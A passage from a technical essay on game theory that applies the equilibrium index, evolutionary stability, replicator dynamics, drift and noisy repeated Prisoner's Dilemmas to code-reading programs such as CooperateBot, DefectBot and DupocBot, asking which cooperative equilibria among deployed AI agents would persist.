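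The theorem also covers any isolated equilibrium, regular or not. Mutual defection in the three-program game is isolated and has index 0, so it isn't sustainable. The cooperative square contains no isolated equilibrium, so it falls outside the definition. For such games, Govindan and colleagues extend the idea to whole components and show that, under a few further axioms, only components with a positive index can qualify. The square has a positive index, so this condition doesn't rule it out.

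Bad norms can be sustainable as well as good ones. Both strict equilibria of the Stag Hunt are sustainable, including the one in which everybody plays safe. An index of +1 also doesn't ensure that players will settle on an equilibrium. Govindan and colleagues describe a game in which two players earn 10 each if they pick the same one of three options and nothing otherwise. The equilibrium in which both players pick each option with probability 1/3 has index +1, but it is unstable under all the natural models of adjustment they consider.

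### Calculating the index with three players

Shapley's formula works only for two players. With more, the usual method is to calculate the determinant of the Jacobian, but this fails if the determinant is zero. The alternative is to change the payoffs slightly and find every equilibrium that appears nearby. Pahl points out that there is no general rule for how small the change must be or for how to find all those equilibria.

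One of Pahl's examples, due to Eilon Solan and Omri Solan, has three players who each choose *a* or *b*. In one equilibrium, all of them choose *a* with probability 1/2. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be small changes to that probability for the second, third and first player. For the players to remain indifferent between *a* and *b*, three conditions must hold:

- First player: *x* − *y* + *xy* = 0
- Second player: *y* − *z* + *yz* = 0
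- Third player: *z* − *x* + *zx* = 0

The determinant is zero at this equilibrium, but substitution still gives the index. The first condition gives *y* = *x*/(1 − *x*), and the second then gives *z* = *x*/(1 − 2*x*). With these values, the third condition becomes 3*x*²/(1 − 2*x*) = 0. Near *x* = 0 the left side is never negative, so its graph touches zero without crossing it. If the third player gets a tiny bonus for choosing *a*, the graph stays above zero there and the equilibrium disappears. Its index is therefore 0.

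Pahl developed an algebraic method for calculating the index from the conditions, without changing any payoffs. It applies to isolated equilibria in which every player uses every strategy. If the Jacobian's rank is one less than the maximum, as in this example, the index can only be 0, +1 or −1, and it is nonzero exactly when the equilibrium survives all small payoff changes. Pahl proves that, without this restriction on rank, the index of such an equilibrium in a three-player game can be any whole number.

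### How large a change, and which equilibrium survives

The index doesn't measure how large a payoff change an equilibrium can withstand. In the Stag Hunt, the joint venture and mutual safety both have an index of +1. If one player abandons the joint venture, that player's payoff drops from 9 to 7, so the equilibrium survives as long as every payoff changes by less than 1. If one player leaves mutual safety, that player's payoff drops from 8 to 0, so the limit is 4. If mutual safety paid only 0.01, its index would still be +1, but the limit would be 0.005.

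The proof in *Characterization of Hyperstability* contains a way to calculate a limit on payoff changes. It uses a boundary around the component that excludes all other equilibria. At every profile on the boundary, at least one player can gain by changing strategy. The limit is half the largest available gain at the profile where that gain is smallest. Payoff changes below this limit cannot create an equilibrium on the boundary, so the indices inside still add up to the same number. If that number isn't zero, an equilibrium remains inside. Anyone who certifies an arrangement could publish the limit along with the index.

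An equilibrium can also survive a change while much of the cooperation disappears. In the three-program game, both players cooperate unless one of them submits DefectBot. If submitting DupocBot lowers a player's payoff by *k*, the frequency of mutual cooperation falls to (1 − *k*)² and each player's expected payoff falls to 2 − 3*k*.

| Cost of DupocBot | Probability of submitting DefectBot | Mutual cooperation | Expected payoff |
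|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 98% | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 81% | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |

The players lose three times the cost, although each submits DupocBot only a third of the time. Most of the loss comes from the defections that keep DupocBot worth submitting.

The index also doesn't determine which member of a component survives. A small bonus for DupocBot selects mutual DupocBot, the member that deters defection most strongly, while a small penalty selects an equilibrium close to the opposite corner of the square, where nothing deters defection. An index of +1 therefore doesn't show whether players in the surviving equilibrium will punish defection.

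Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2023) proved in *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* that this freedom is very general. Their result covers any finite set of profiles close enough to a component, with each profile assigned +1 or −1 so that the values sum to the component's index. Once suitable duplicate strategies are added, an arbitrarily small payoff change can make those profiles the only equilibria nearby, with the assigned values as their indices. The cooperative square has index +1, so such a change could make almost any of its members the only equilibrium nearby.

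A hyperstable component can still contain weakly dominated programs such as CooperateBot. Govindan and Wilson's slides *Characterizations of Stability* recommend using the index to find a hyperstable component and then selecting within it. In the three-program game, the index picks out the cooperative square, and ruling out weakly dominated programs leaves mutual DupocBot. Developers who want that equilibrium to survive could make it strict by subsidizing the proof search by slightly more than the search costs.

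## Testing against invasion and drift: evolutionary stability

The tests so far concern two players who have settled on an equilibrium and may have a reason to leave it. Cooperation can also break down when nobody reasons about equilibria. Suppose thousands of developers deploy agents that meet at random, and developers tend to copy whichever program has been earning more. The mix of programs then changes, and a rare program can take over. Biologists developed the tests for this situation, with natural selection in place of copying.

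### Strategies that resist newcomers

Write E(*a*, *b*) for the payoff of strategy *a* against strategy *b*. A strategy *s* is an *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS) if one of these conditions holds for every other strategy *m*, including mixtures:

- E(*s*, *s*) > E(*m*, *s*), so *m* does worse against the established strategy.
- E(*s*, *s*) = E(*m*, *s*) and E(*s*, *m*) > E(*m*, *m*), so the two tie against the established strategy, but *s* does better against *m*.

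When *m* is rare, almost every opponent uses *s*, so payoffs against *m* matter only if *s* and *m* earn the same payoff against *s*. A strategy is *neutrally stable* if it meets the same conditions with ≥ in place of the final >. No rare newcomer can then beat it, but some may do equally well.

In the three-program game, DefectBot is not even neutrally stable. In a population of DefectBots with a small share *e* of DupocBots, DefectBot earns 0 and DupocBot earns 2*e*, because DupocBots cooperate with each other. DupocBot resists DefectBot, because when nearly everyone uses DupocBot, a DefectBot earns 0 and a DupocBot earns almost 2. But a CooperateBot earns exactly as much as a DupocBot when there are no DefectBots, so DupocBot is neutrally stable but not an ESS, and the game has no ESS.

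Evolutionary stability is a demanding test. Van Damme proved that if a strategy *s* is evolutionarily stable, both players using *s* is a proper equilibrium. Neutral stability is much weaker. A population of half CooperateBots and half DupocBots is neutrally stable, since DefectBot earns less against it, yet it fails Selten's test for perfect equilibrium, which is weaker than proper equilibrium. Selection doesn't remove a program for doing badly against opponents that are absent from the population.

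An ESS can be hard to recognize because newcomers must be tested in combination as well as one at a time, since two that fail separately may succeed together. Suppose an established strategy earns 1 against everything, and two new ones each earn 1 against it, 0 against their own kind and 3 against each other. Either newcomer alone would die out. An even mixture of the two can invade, because it earns 1.5 against itself while the established strategy earns only 1 against it. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of strategies that tie with the established one. Checking whether a given strategy is an ESS is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as intractable as checking properness. Deciding whether a game has an ESS at all is believed to be even harder.

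### How the shares change

The standard model of copying is the *replicator dynamics*. If a program has share *x* of the population and earns *f*, its share changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *f̄*), where *f̄* is the population's average earnings. A program's share grows if it earns more than the average, but a program with share 0 stays at 0.

Let *c*, *d* and *p* now be the population shares of CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot. As before, DupocBot does better than DefectBot when 2*p* is greater than *c*. Substituting *p* = 1 − *c* − *d* gives the condition

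3*c* + 2*d* < 2

When there are no DefectBots, this is the familiar limit of 2/3 on CooperateBot's share. If CooperateBot's share is higher than that, the first few DefectBots to appear earn more than any other bot and begin to spread.

What happens next is less bleak than it sounds. CooperateBot always earns *d* less than DupocBot, so the defectors eat into the CooperateBots faster than into the DupocBots. The population average is 2(1 − *d*)² + 2*cd*, which is lower than DupocBot's payoff by 2*dp*. DupocBot's share therefore never falls while DefectBots are present, even in the period when DefectBot earns more. Dividing the growth equations by one another gives the path the population follows, where *K* is a constant set by the starting point:

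*d*/*p* = 2 ln(*c*/*p*) − *c*/*p* + *K*

Suppose the population is 90% CooperateBots and 10% DupocBots when a handful of DefectBots arrive. DefectBot's share climbs to about 65%, and the average payoff drops from 2 to 0.43. With few CooperateBots left to exploit, the DefectBots then die out, leaving about 90% DupocBots and 10% CooperateBots. The same equation implies that every population that starts with all three programs ends up fully cooperative. Duclaux and colleagues likewise find that replicator dynamics can select cooperation among programs that read each other's code.

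This kind of recovery requires some DupocBots to remain. If CooperateBot has replaced them all, the defectors take over completely and stay until someone introduces DupocBot again.

### How chance removes the protection

Replicator dynamics assume an infinite population, where chance effects average out. In a finite population, the numbers of two equally successful programs change at random, which biologists call *drift*.

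To find the chance that drift carries CooperateBot past the danger point, suppose one CooperateBot appears among 99 DupocBots. Neither program has an advantage, so the expected number of CooperateBots stays at 1. Eventually the number reaches either 0 or 67, the first whole number above two-thirds of the population. If *q* is the probability of reaching 67, then 67*q* = 1, so *q* is about 1.5%. If half of the 100 programs are already CooperateBots, the probability is 50/67, or about 75%. With one CooperateBot in a population of 10,000, it is about 1 in 6,700.

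CooperateBot never defects, so it does damage only by displacing the programs that punish defection. *But Some Neutrally Stable Strategies are More Neutrally Stable than Others* (van Veelen, 2010) distinguishes neutrally stable strategies by whether the neutral newcomers they admit can allow others with a real advantage to invade. If they can't, the strategy is *robust against indirect invasions*. It then forms, together with its direct and indirect neutral newcomers, a set to which the replicator dynamics return after any small disturbance. DupocBot fails this test because CooperateBot can replace it without any advantage, and DefectBot can then invade. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that every equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same weakness when the game is likely enough to continue.

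### Cycles in a finite population

These steps form a loop in which DupocBot replaces DefectBot, CooperateBot drifts in, and DefectBot invades again. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found the same loop in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their three strategies were always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Always defect was the only strict equilibrium, and the classical theory of infinite populations predicts that it wins. Their finite populations instead moved from always defect to tit-for-tat to always cooperate, then back to always defect. Averaged over time, the population could consist almost entirely of tit-for-tat players.

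We can work out how long a population of programs would spend at each stage. Suppose there are 100 programs, and a program's fitness is 10 plus its average payoff. At each step, one program is copied with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a program picked at random. Very rarely, the copy switches to one of the other two strategies. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2004) showed that when such changes are rare enough, the population spends almost all its time with every program using the same strategy, so we only need the chance that a single newcomer takes over.

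| Established program | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | DupocBot | 3.4% |
| DupocBot | CooperateBot | 1% |
| CooperateBot | DupocBot | 1% |
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 8.1% |

The two remaining transitions each have a chance below 0.001%. In a population of 100, a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage has a 1% chance of taking over. DupocBot's chance against DefectBot is higher than that, so it has a real advantage. Tit-for-tat's advantage over always defect can be smaller. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives tit-for-tat a 1.3% chance of taking over from always defect in a population of the same size.

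In the long run, the population consists of DupocBots 73% of the time, DefectBots 19% and CooperateBots 8%. It cooperates about four-fifths of the time, but each period of cooperation eventually ends. A larger population helps sustain cooperation because drift is slower. With 10,000 programs, the population consists of DupocBots 97% of the time and DefectBots less than 3%.

This favorable result depends on CooperateBot having no advantage over DupocBot. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) adds occasional errors to the same three strategies for the repeated game. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other for a long time, so always cooperate earns more than tit-for-tat in a tit-for-tat population and spreads quickly. In large populations with rare mutations, the long-run distribution then consists entirely of always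 defect.

### What a small cost does

If a proof search lowers its owner's payoff by *k*, CooperateBot gains a similar advantage. One equilibrium with index +1 then remains near the cooperative square, as the previous section showed.

Under the replicator dynamics, however, the population moves away from the equilibrium. When DefectBot's share is below *k*, DupocBot's cost exceeds its benefit, so CooperateBot gains on it. DefectBots then multiply, and DupocBot recovers only after they have become common. Near the equilibrium, the oscillations grow at the rate *k*/3. With *k* = 0.1, each swing is about 2.4 times as large as the one before. Replicator dynamics with three strategies have no stable cycles, so the swings keep growing until DupocBot is so rare that its cost exceeds its benefit even among DefectBots. Almost every starting mixture therefore ends in universal defection, however small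 the cost. With no cost, every starting mixture of the three programs ended in full cooperation.

The contrast is much smaller in a finite population. With 100 programs and a cost of 0.01, the population still uses DupocBot about 72% of the time, down from 73%, because chance matters much more than the small difference in payoff. Imhof and colleagues similarly found in 2005 that a finite population mostly avoided always defect, even though it was the only strict equilibrium. The small subsidy for DupocBot suggested earlier would be safer than relying on chance, because it would also make DupocBot an ESS.

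### What the index implies about adjustment

Replicator dynamics are only one model of how players adjust. Some developers may experiment with programs that nobody uses yet, and others may copy the most successful competitor at once. It would be useful to know which equilibria could be stable under any reasonable adjustment rule. An equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if a population that starts close enough to it stays close and eventually returns to it.

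Demichelis and Ritzberger (2000) show in *From evolutionary to strategic stability* that if any dynamic from a broad class makes a component of equilibria asymptotically stable, the component's index must equal its *Euler characteristic*. This number depends only on a shape's topology. It is 1 for a point, a line segment or a filled square, and 0 for a ring.

The reason comes from counting rest points, the states where a population stops changing. Around an asymptotically stable component, we can draw a boundary that the population crosses only inward. By a classical theorem of topology, the rest points inside, counted with signs as for the index, add up to the Euler characteristic. The index also gives this total for every dynamic in the class, so it must equal the Euler characteristic.

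Mutual defection in the three-program game is a single point, so its Euler characteristic is 1, but its index is 0. Because these differ, no dynamic in the class can make it asymptotically stable. In the forward induction game, the equilibrium in which Player 1 enters and the players choose Top and Left is strict and has index +1. The indices must add up to +1, so the component in which Player 1 stays out also has index 0, as Pahl and Pimienta point out. In that component, Player 2 plans to choose Right with probability at least 1/3. Player 2 never has to carry out this plan, so it can drift, and once the probability falls below 1/3, Player 1 does better by entering. Player 2's unused plan plays the same role as DupocBot's unused readiness to defect.

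The cooperative square has Euler characteristic 1 and index +1, so it meets the condition, but the condition is necessary, not sufficient. Under the replicator dynamics, any mixture of CooperateBot and DupocBot is a rest point, including mixtures with more than 2/3 CooperateBots, which are not equilibria. A population with 67% CooperateBots and no DefectBots is just outside the square and would stay there. Adding a few DefectBots would push it back inside after a small outbreak of defection. With 90% CooperateBots, the outbreak would be the large one described above. These results depend on the choice of dynamic. If developers also tried out unused programs, the population would not stay at rest outside the square.

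Some games have several components, all with Euler characteristic 1 and none with index +1. Govindan and colleagues conclude that no component of such a game can be asymptotically stable, so an adjusting population may never settle.

The theorem also links selection to the tests for perfectly rational players. Demichelis and Ritzberger prove that a potentially stable component contains a strategically stable set if its Euler characteristic isn't zero. If it is zero, a slight change to the dynamic can remove every rest point nearby. In *Evolution and Strategic Stability*, Swinkels (1992) had already found a simple condition under which a set of strategy profiles has a strategically stable subset, and this condition arises naturally in evolutionary settings. Developers who only copy what has succeeded can therefore end up at equilibria that satisfy very strict standards of rationality.

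### Noise that never stops

Asymptotic stability covers recovery from a single small disturbance. If errors keep occurring, enough of them will eventually coincide to push a population out of any equilibrium. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, worked out the consequences in papers published in 1993. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the error rate approaches zero. Finding such equilibria involves counting the simultaneous errors needed to move from each equilibrium to the others.

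In the Stag Hunt discussed earlier, the joint venture pays 9 each and playing safe together pays 8, but joining is worthwhile only if at least 80% of the others join. Suppose 10 agents meet one another in each round, and each picks the best reply to what the others did in the last round. Each agent also has a 1% chance per round of picking the other option by mistake.

Each agent keeps joining only if at least eight of the other nine joined, so when everyone is joining, two simultaneous mistakes are enough to make the remaining eight agents switch to safety. This happens about once every 230 rounds. Restoring the joint venture when everyone is playing safe takes nine simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once every 100 quadrillion rounds. The agents will therefore spend nearly all their time at the equilibrium that pays less. Noise favors the option that remains best when many others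 don't choose it, even if another option pays more when everyone chooses it.

Economists call an equilibrium of a symmetric two-by-two game *risk-dominant* if its strategy is the best reply to an opponent who chooses each option half the time. Here safety earns 7.5 against such an opponent and joining earns 4.5. In games like this one, with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable one.

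The prediction may be irrelevant in a large population because it would take so long to come true. With 100 agents, it takes 20 simultaneous mistakes to end the joint venture. At a 1% error rate, the chance of that in any round is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, so at one round per second the expected wait is far longer than the age of the universe. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent, and one faulty update that reaches a fifth of the agents would end the venture immediately.

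The number of errors needed to begin each stage of the cycle doesn't determine the long-run shares in the three-program game, because a single newcomer is always enough. The shares had to be calculated from each newcomer's chance of taking over.

A third strategy can also change which equilibrium noise selects. Imhof and colleagues (2007) compared always defect with win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last action after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Suppose cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2.5. Players using win-stay, lose-shift earn about 1.5 per round among themselves, while defectors earn about 0. But win-stay, lose-shift does better only if more than two-thirds of the population uses it, so always defect is risk-dominant and wins in the long run. When Imhof and colleagues added tit-for-tat and always cooperate, a population of 10,000 used win-stay, lose-shift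 96.5% of the time. Tit-for-tat displaced the defectors, but win-stay, lose-shift then displaced tit-for-tat, which accounted for only 0.06% of the long-run total.

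## Repeated interaction with errors

How well strategies such as tit-for-tat work depends on how long the game is likely to last. Suppose that after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play another with probability δ, the *continuation probability*. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and two players who always cooperate expect a total payoff of 2/(1 − δ) each.

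Cooperation requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, so neither could reward cooperation in the round before, and the same reasoning would lead back to defection in the first round. When the end is uncertain and δ is high enough, repetition can support any feasible average payoffs that give both players more than mutual defection, a result known as the *folk theorem*. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so are many other patterns of play, including permanent defection.

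Errors help tell these equilibria apart. Suppose each player does the opposite of what it intended in 1% of rounds, and both players see what actually happened.

### Three responses to a mistake

A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. Anyone who defects against this strategy gets 3 once and 0 afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

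If each player errs in 1% of rounds, both act as intended with probability 0.99² = 0.9801, so the chance of a mistake in any round is 1.99%. The first mistake ends cooperation for good, and it comes after about 1/0.0199 ≈ 50 rounds on average. If the game lasts 100 rounds on average, the players intend to cooperate in only about 34 of them.

*Tit-for-tat* has the same threshold. A player who defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat earns 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on. Its discounted total is (3 − δ)/(1 − δ²), which is no more than 2/(1 − δ) if δ ≥ 1/3.

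A mistake between two tit-for-tat players starts the same alternation, and only another mistake can end it. If a player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, mutual cooperation returns. If a player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both players start defecting. Either phase lasts until the next mistake, which restarts the alternation. Every second phase is therefore an alternation, and the phases between are equally likely to be mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Mistakes are equally frequent in every phase, so all phases last equally long on average. The players therefore spend half their time alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. During an alternation each player is the lone defector half the time, so each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, and the average payoff is (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1. If mistakes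 are rarer, the players take longer to reach this average, but it stays the same.

*Win-stay, lose-shift* cooperates if both players took the same action in the previous round and defects otherwise. After one player defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, and both cooperate in the round after that. A player who defects deliberately earns 3 and then 0, instead of 2 in each round. Later rounds are unaffected, so defecting is not profitable if 2 + 2δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/2. Each mistake lowers the pair's total payoff by 2 in the first round and 4 in the second, an average of 3 per player.

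| Strategy | Lowest continuation probability | After one mistake | Long-run payoff per round with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/3 | Permanent defection | 0.02 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1/3 | Alternation until another mistake | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1/2 | Cooperation resumes two rounds later | 1.94 |

The rule that lets win-stay, lose-shift recover quickly also makes it cooperate in every second round against a permanent defector, so it loses 0.5 per round on average. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a strategy that avoids this by remembering two rounds. It normally plays tit-for-tat. After its own mistake it defects once more, then cooperates while its partner retaliates, and mutual cooperation resumes in the next round. Recovery takes one round longer than with win-stay, lose-shift, and each player loses 4 instead of 3.

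The order of moves also matters. Many AI agents take turns, for example when they exchange messages. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay, lose-shift corrects errors when players alternate. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, every stable cooperative strategy that remembers only the last round must randomize after mutual defection in alternating games, and none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable.

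### How mistakes make evolutionary stability possible

Without errors, no strategy in the repeated game does better than every rare newcomer. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) established this for strategies that don't randomize. In a population that plays tit-for-tat, a newcomer that retaliates only after two defections in a row always cooperates, so it earns the same as tit-for-tat. Suppose a second newcomer defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Tit-for-tat and the second newcomer take turns defecting, and tit-for-tat earns about 1 per round. Against the second newcomer, the tolerant one ignores the first defection and earns about 2.

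Every pure strategy has this weakness, because two players who use it never reach some situations. A newcomer can behave differently in those situations without doing worse, and a second newcomer can create them.

If players sometimes make mistakes, they eventually reach every situation. Boyd (1989), *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of actions. Tit-for-tat fails this test. If Bob defects by mistake and Alice retaliates, the two begin taking turns defecting. If she forgives him, she earns 2/(1 − δ), which is more whenever δ is above 1/3. A modified tit-for-tat and permanent defection both pass. Win-stay, lose-shift also passes if δ is above 1/2 and mistakes are rare. After a round in which only one player defects, each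 player's partner is about to defect, so cooperating would earn −1 instead of 0 and delay the return to cooperation by a round.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, reached a conclusion more favorable to cooperation. If players are very patient and mistakes are rare, any evolutionarily stable strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma must earn almost 2 per round. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, explains why, using the same payoffs as here. Suppose everyone alternates between cooperating and defecting in step with their partner, and defects forever once either player breaks the pattern. They average 1 per round, and without mistakes no newcomer can do better. But a mistake eventually breaks the pattern, and a newcomer can then cooperate once as a signal. If its partner does the same, both cooperate from then on and earn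 2 per round; otherwise, the newcomer defects like everyone else.

This seems to conflict with Boyd's result that permanent defection can be stable. The two results differ in how they treat the loss from signalling a willingness to cooperate. Suppose a newcomer to a population of defectors signals by cooperating in the first round, then continues only if its partner cooperated too. It loses 1 against an ordinary defector. Against another newcomer it earns 2/(1 − δ), while a defector would earn 3. If newcomers make up 1% of the population, they do better than the defectors when the game lasts more than 51 rounds on average. Any given share of newcomers succeeds if the game is long enough, but for any given length of game, a small enough share fails. If players care only about their long-run average payoff, the first-round loss makes no difference to them.

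Strategic stability divides strategies in a similar way. *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable* (Norman, 2018) shows that neither permanent defection nor grim trigger is strategically stable for players who care only about long-run averages. Under some small trembles, a partner accidentally reciprocates an attempt to cooperate, which makes the attempt worthwhile. By contrast, a set of strategies that behave like win-stay, lose-shift in all but finitely many rounds contains a stable set. The result is weaker when players discount the future, because smaller trembles then defeat defection only if the players are more patient.

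Not every game rewards efficiency in this way. Maskin describes one in which two players settle for 2 each, although other outcomes would give them a total of 5. Whoever deviates first gets 1 in every later round, while the other gets 4. Once this punishment starts, a newcomer cannot spread by offering something better, because the players already receive the highest possible total.

### Invasion by small steps

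In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) tested whether indirect invasions shape evolution by simulating populations of 512 and 1,024 programs. Each program could grow to any size, and random mutations added or removed parts of it or changed its responses. Each payoff was 1 higher than the one used here, and δ was 0.75. The populations kept moving between cooperation and defection.

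Cooperation broke down through the same drift toward unconditional cooperation as in the previous section. Recovery also takes two steps. In a population of defectors, a program that defects first and then copies its partner behaves exactly like the others, so it can spread by chance. A program that cooperates in the first two rounds can then invade, because the copiers return its cooperation. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies don't end the cycle, and that how agents explore new strategies matters more.

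Mistakes can block some of these steps. When win-stay, lose-shift plays an unconditional cooperator, the first mistake by either player makes win-stay, lose-shift defect until another mistake occurs. Over a long game, win-stay, lose-shift averages 2.5 and the cooperator only 0.5. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't easily spread by chance in a population of win-stay, lose-shift players, who average almost 2 against each other. But if a game lasts only four rounds on average and the error rate is 1%, most pairs never make a mistake, so selection against unconditional cooperation is much weaker.

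Cooperation also depends on the size and variety of the population. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated strategies that respond to one or two previous rounds and occasionally take an unintended action. Populations of 1,000, in which about 1% of players adopted a random strategy in each generation, reached the maximum payoff in every version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tested. Much smaller populations often failed to reach it, as did large ones in which players rarely tried new strategies. In large populations, a diverse mix of strategies slowed the drift toward leniency that usually ended cooperation. If the same holds for AI agents, cooperation could be less durable when everyone deploys the same cooperative program.

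Cooperation in groups also depends on errors being present but rare. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) finds that strategies of cooperating only if enough others do can be evolutionarily stable under these conditions. As errors become more common, the least tolerant strategies lose stability first.

### When the other player doesn't see the error

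A misread action causes a different problem from a mistaken one, because only one player's record is wrong. Suppose nobody acts by mistake, but each player misreads the other's action 1% of the time and neither knows what the other saw.

Under grim trigger, Alice should defect forever if she sees Bob defect in the first round. But she knows that Bob's strategy cooperates in that round, so she must have misread his action, and he will almost certainly cooperate again. If she retaliates, she earns 3 in the next round and 0 after that. If she ignores what she saw and keeps cooperating, she can expect roughly 2/(1 − δ). Cooperating is better when δ is above 1/3, the same condition that makes cooperation worthwhile without errors. But if Alice ignores apparent defections, Bob can defect without punishment. Win-stay, lose-shift has the same problem when δ is above 1/2.

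Game theorists avoided this problem with *belief-free equilibria*, in which each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other has seen, so neither needs to guess what the other saw. One example is a generous version of tit-for-tat, in which Alice always cooperates after seeing cooperation and cooperates with probability *q* after seeing defection.

If Bob cooperates, it costs him 1. Alice then sees cooperation with probability 0.99 instead of 0.01, which makes her 0.98(1 − *q*) more likely to cooperate in the next round. Her cooperation is worth 3 to him, so he is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if:

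3 × δ × 0.98(1 − *q*) = 1

With δ = 0.9, this gives *q* ≈ 0.62, so Alice forgives 62% of the defections she sees. If Bob uses the same strategy, both cooperate about 99.4% of the time in the long run.

This arrangement is weak because Bob has no reason to prefer generous tit-for-tat to any other strategy. A permanent defector earns as much against Alice as Bob does. Against another defector, it earns 0, while generous tit-for-tat loses about 0.63 per round. Defectors therefore do better overall as soon as there are any, and they take over. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, proves that no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless the players only repeat equilibria of the single-round game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means permanent defection.

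Heller combines this with a 2013 result by Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi, who showed that, generically, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how players observe one another. Together, the results suggest that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, only permanent defection survives both those changes and small groups of newcomers.

Cooperation can still be evolutionarily stable if the two players nearly always see the same thing, even when it is wrong, and neutrally stable if they reliably tell each other what they saw. Designers could use either condition. Two AI agents that act on a shared log would meet the first, since both would see the same errors. Heller leaves open whether anything can stabilize cooperation when players misread actions independently and cannot communicate.

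### Strangers with a few committed agents among them

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can't retaliate, so they have to rely on the partner's record. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin study a large population in which each agent sees a small random sample of its partner's past actions. They add a few *committed agents*, who follow fixed strategies regardless of payoff. Even a tiny share of committed agents makes several earlier proposals for sustaining cooperation fail. In one of these proposals, agents cooperate until they meet a defector and then defect against everyone, so a single committed defector can cause defection to spread through the population.

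Whether strategies other than permanent defection work depends on when defection is most tempting. If a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, permanent defection is the only perfect equilibrium among strategies that depend only on the partner's record. Agents in such games gain least by defecting against partners who seem likely to defect, so any cooperation would go mainly to partners with bad records, including permanent defectors.

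If defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, cooperation can survive when agents see at least two of their partner's past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some of them defect, just often enough that the immediate gain from defecting equals the later loss.

The standard payoffs lie exactly on the border, since the gain from defecting is 1 whether the other player cooperates or defects. Raising the temptation payoff from 3 to 3.1 rules out cooperation, while lowering the sucker's payoff from −1 to −1.1 makes it possible. Few developers could know their payoffs that precisely.

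A fuller record makes cooperation less sensitive to the payoffs. If agents also see what the partner's opponents did in the sampled rounds, cooperation is possible when a lone defector gains less than half of what the victim loses. Here the defector gains 1 and the victim loses 3, so the temptation payoff could rise to almost 3.5 and cooperation would still be possible. If the record includes only actions toward cooperators, cooperation is possible in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents can punish defectors without damaging their own records.

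Other record systems sustain cooperation only under stricter conditions. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) gives a condition under which cooperation resists small groups of newcomers when noise is rare and players interact for a long time. The standard payoffs do not meet this condition. The sucker's payoff would have to fall below −2, and at that point only about half the players would cooperate.

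Committed agents can also help cooperation. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) recounts a 1982 result by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson about a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. If there is a small chance that one player is an automaton playing tit-for-tat, the players cooperate most of the time in a long enough game, because a player gains by acting like the automaton. This result assumes that the automaton plays tit-for-tat. Aumann and Sorin instead allowed for many automata with short memories, and found that all equilibria without randomization were close to optimal. Their theorem covers only games in which one outcome is best for both players, which excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also requires short memories, because a player won't risk an experiment if the partner might punish it forever.

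### Slight uncertainty about payoffs

Even players who make no mistakes and read every action correctly may be unsure what their partner wants. Chassang and Takahashi (2009), in *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games*, study games in which there is a small chance each round that one player has an overwhelming reason to defect. That player knows when this happens, but the other gets only a rough signal of it. A player may then defect because the partner might have such a reason, and the partner may defect because it expects that defection.

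In their example, grim trigger survives such fears if cooperating is the better choice against a partner who defects half the time. Cooperating earns 2/(1 − δ) if the partner cooperates and −1 if it defects. Defecting earns 3 or 0. The comparison is therefore:

½ × 2/(1 − δ) − ½ > ½ × 3

This holds when δ is above 1/2, whereas grim trigger needs only 1/3 when the payoffs are certain.

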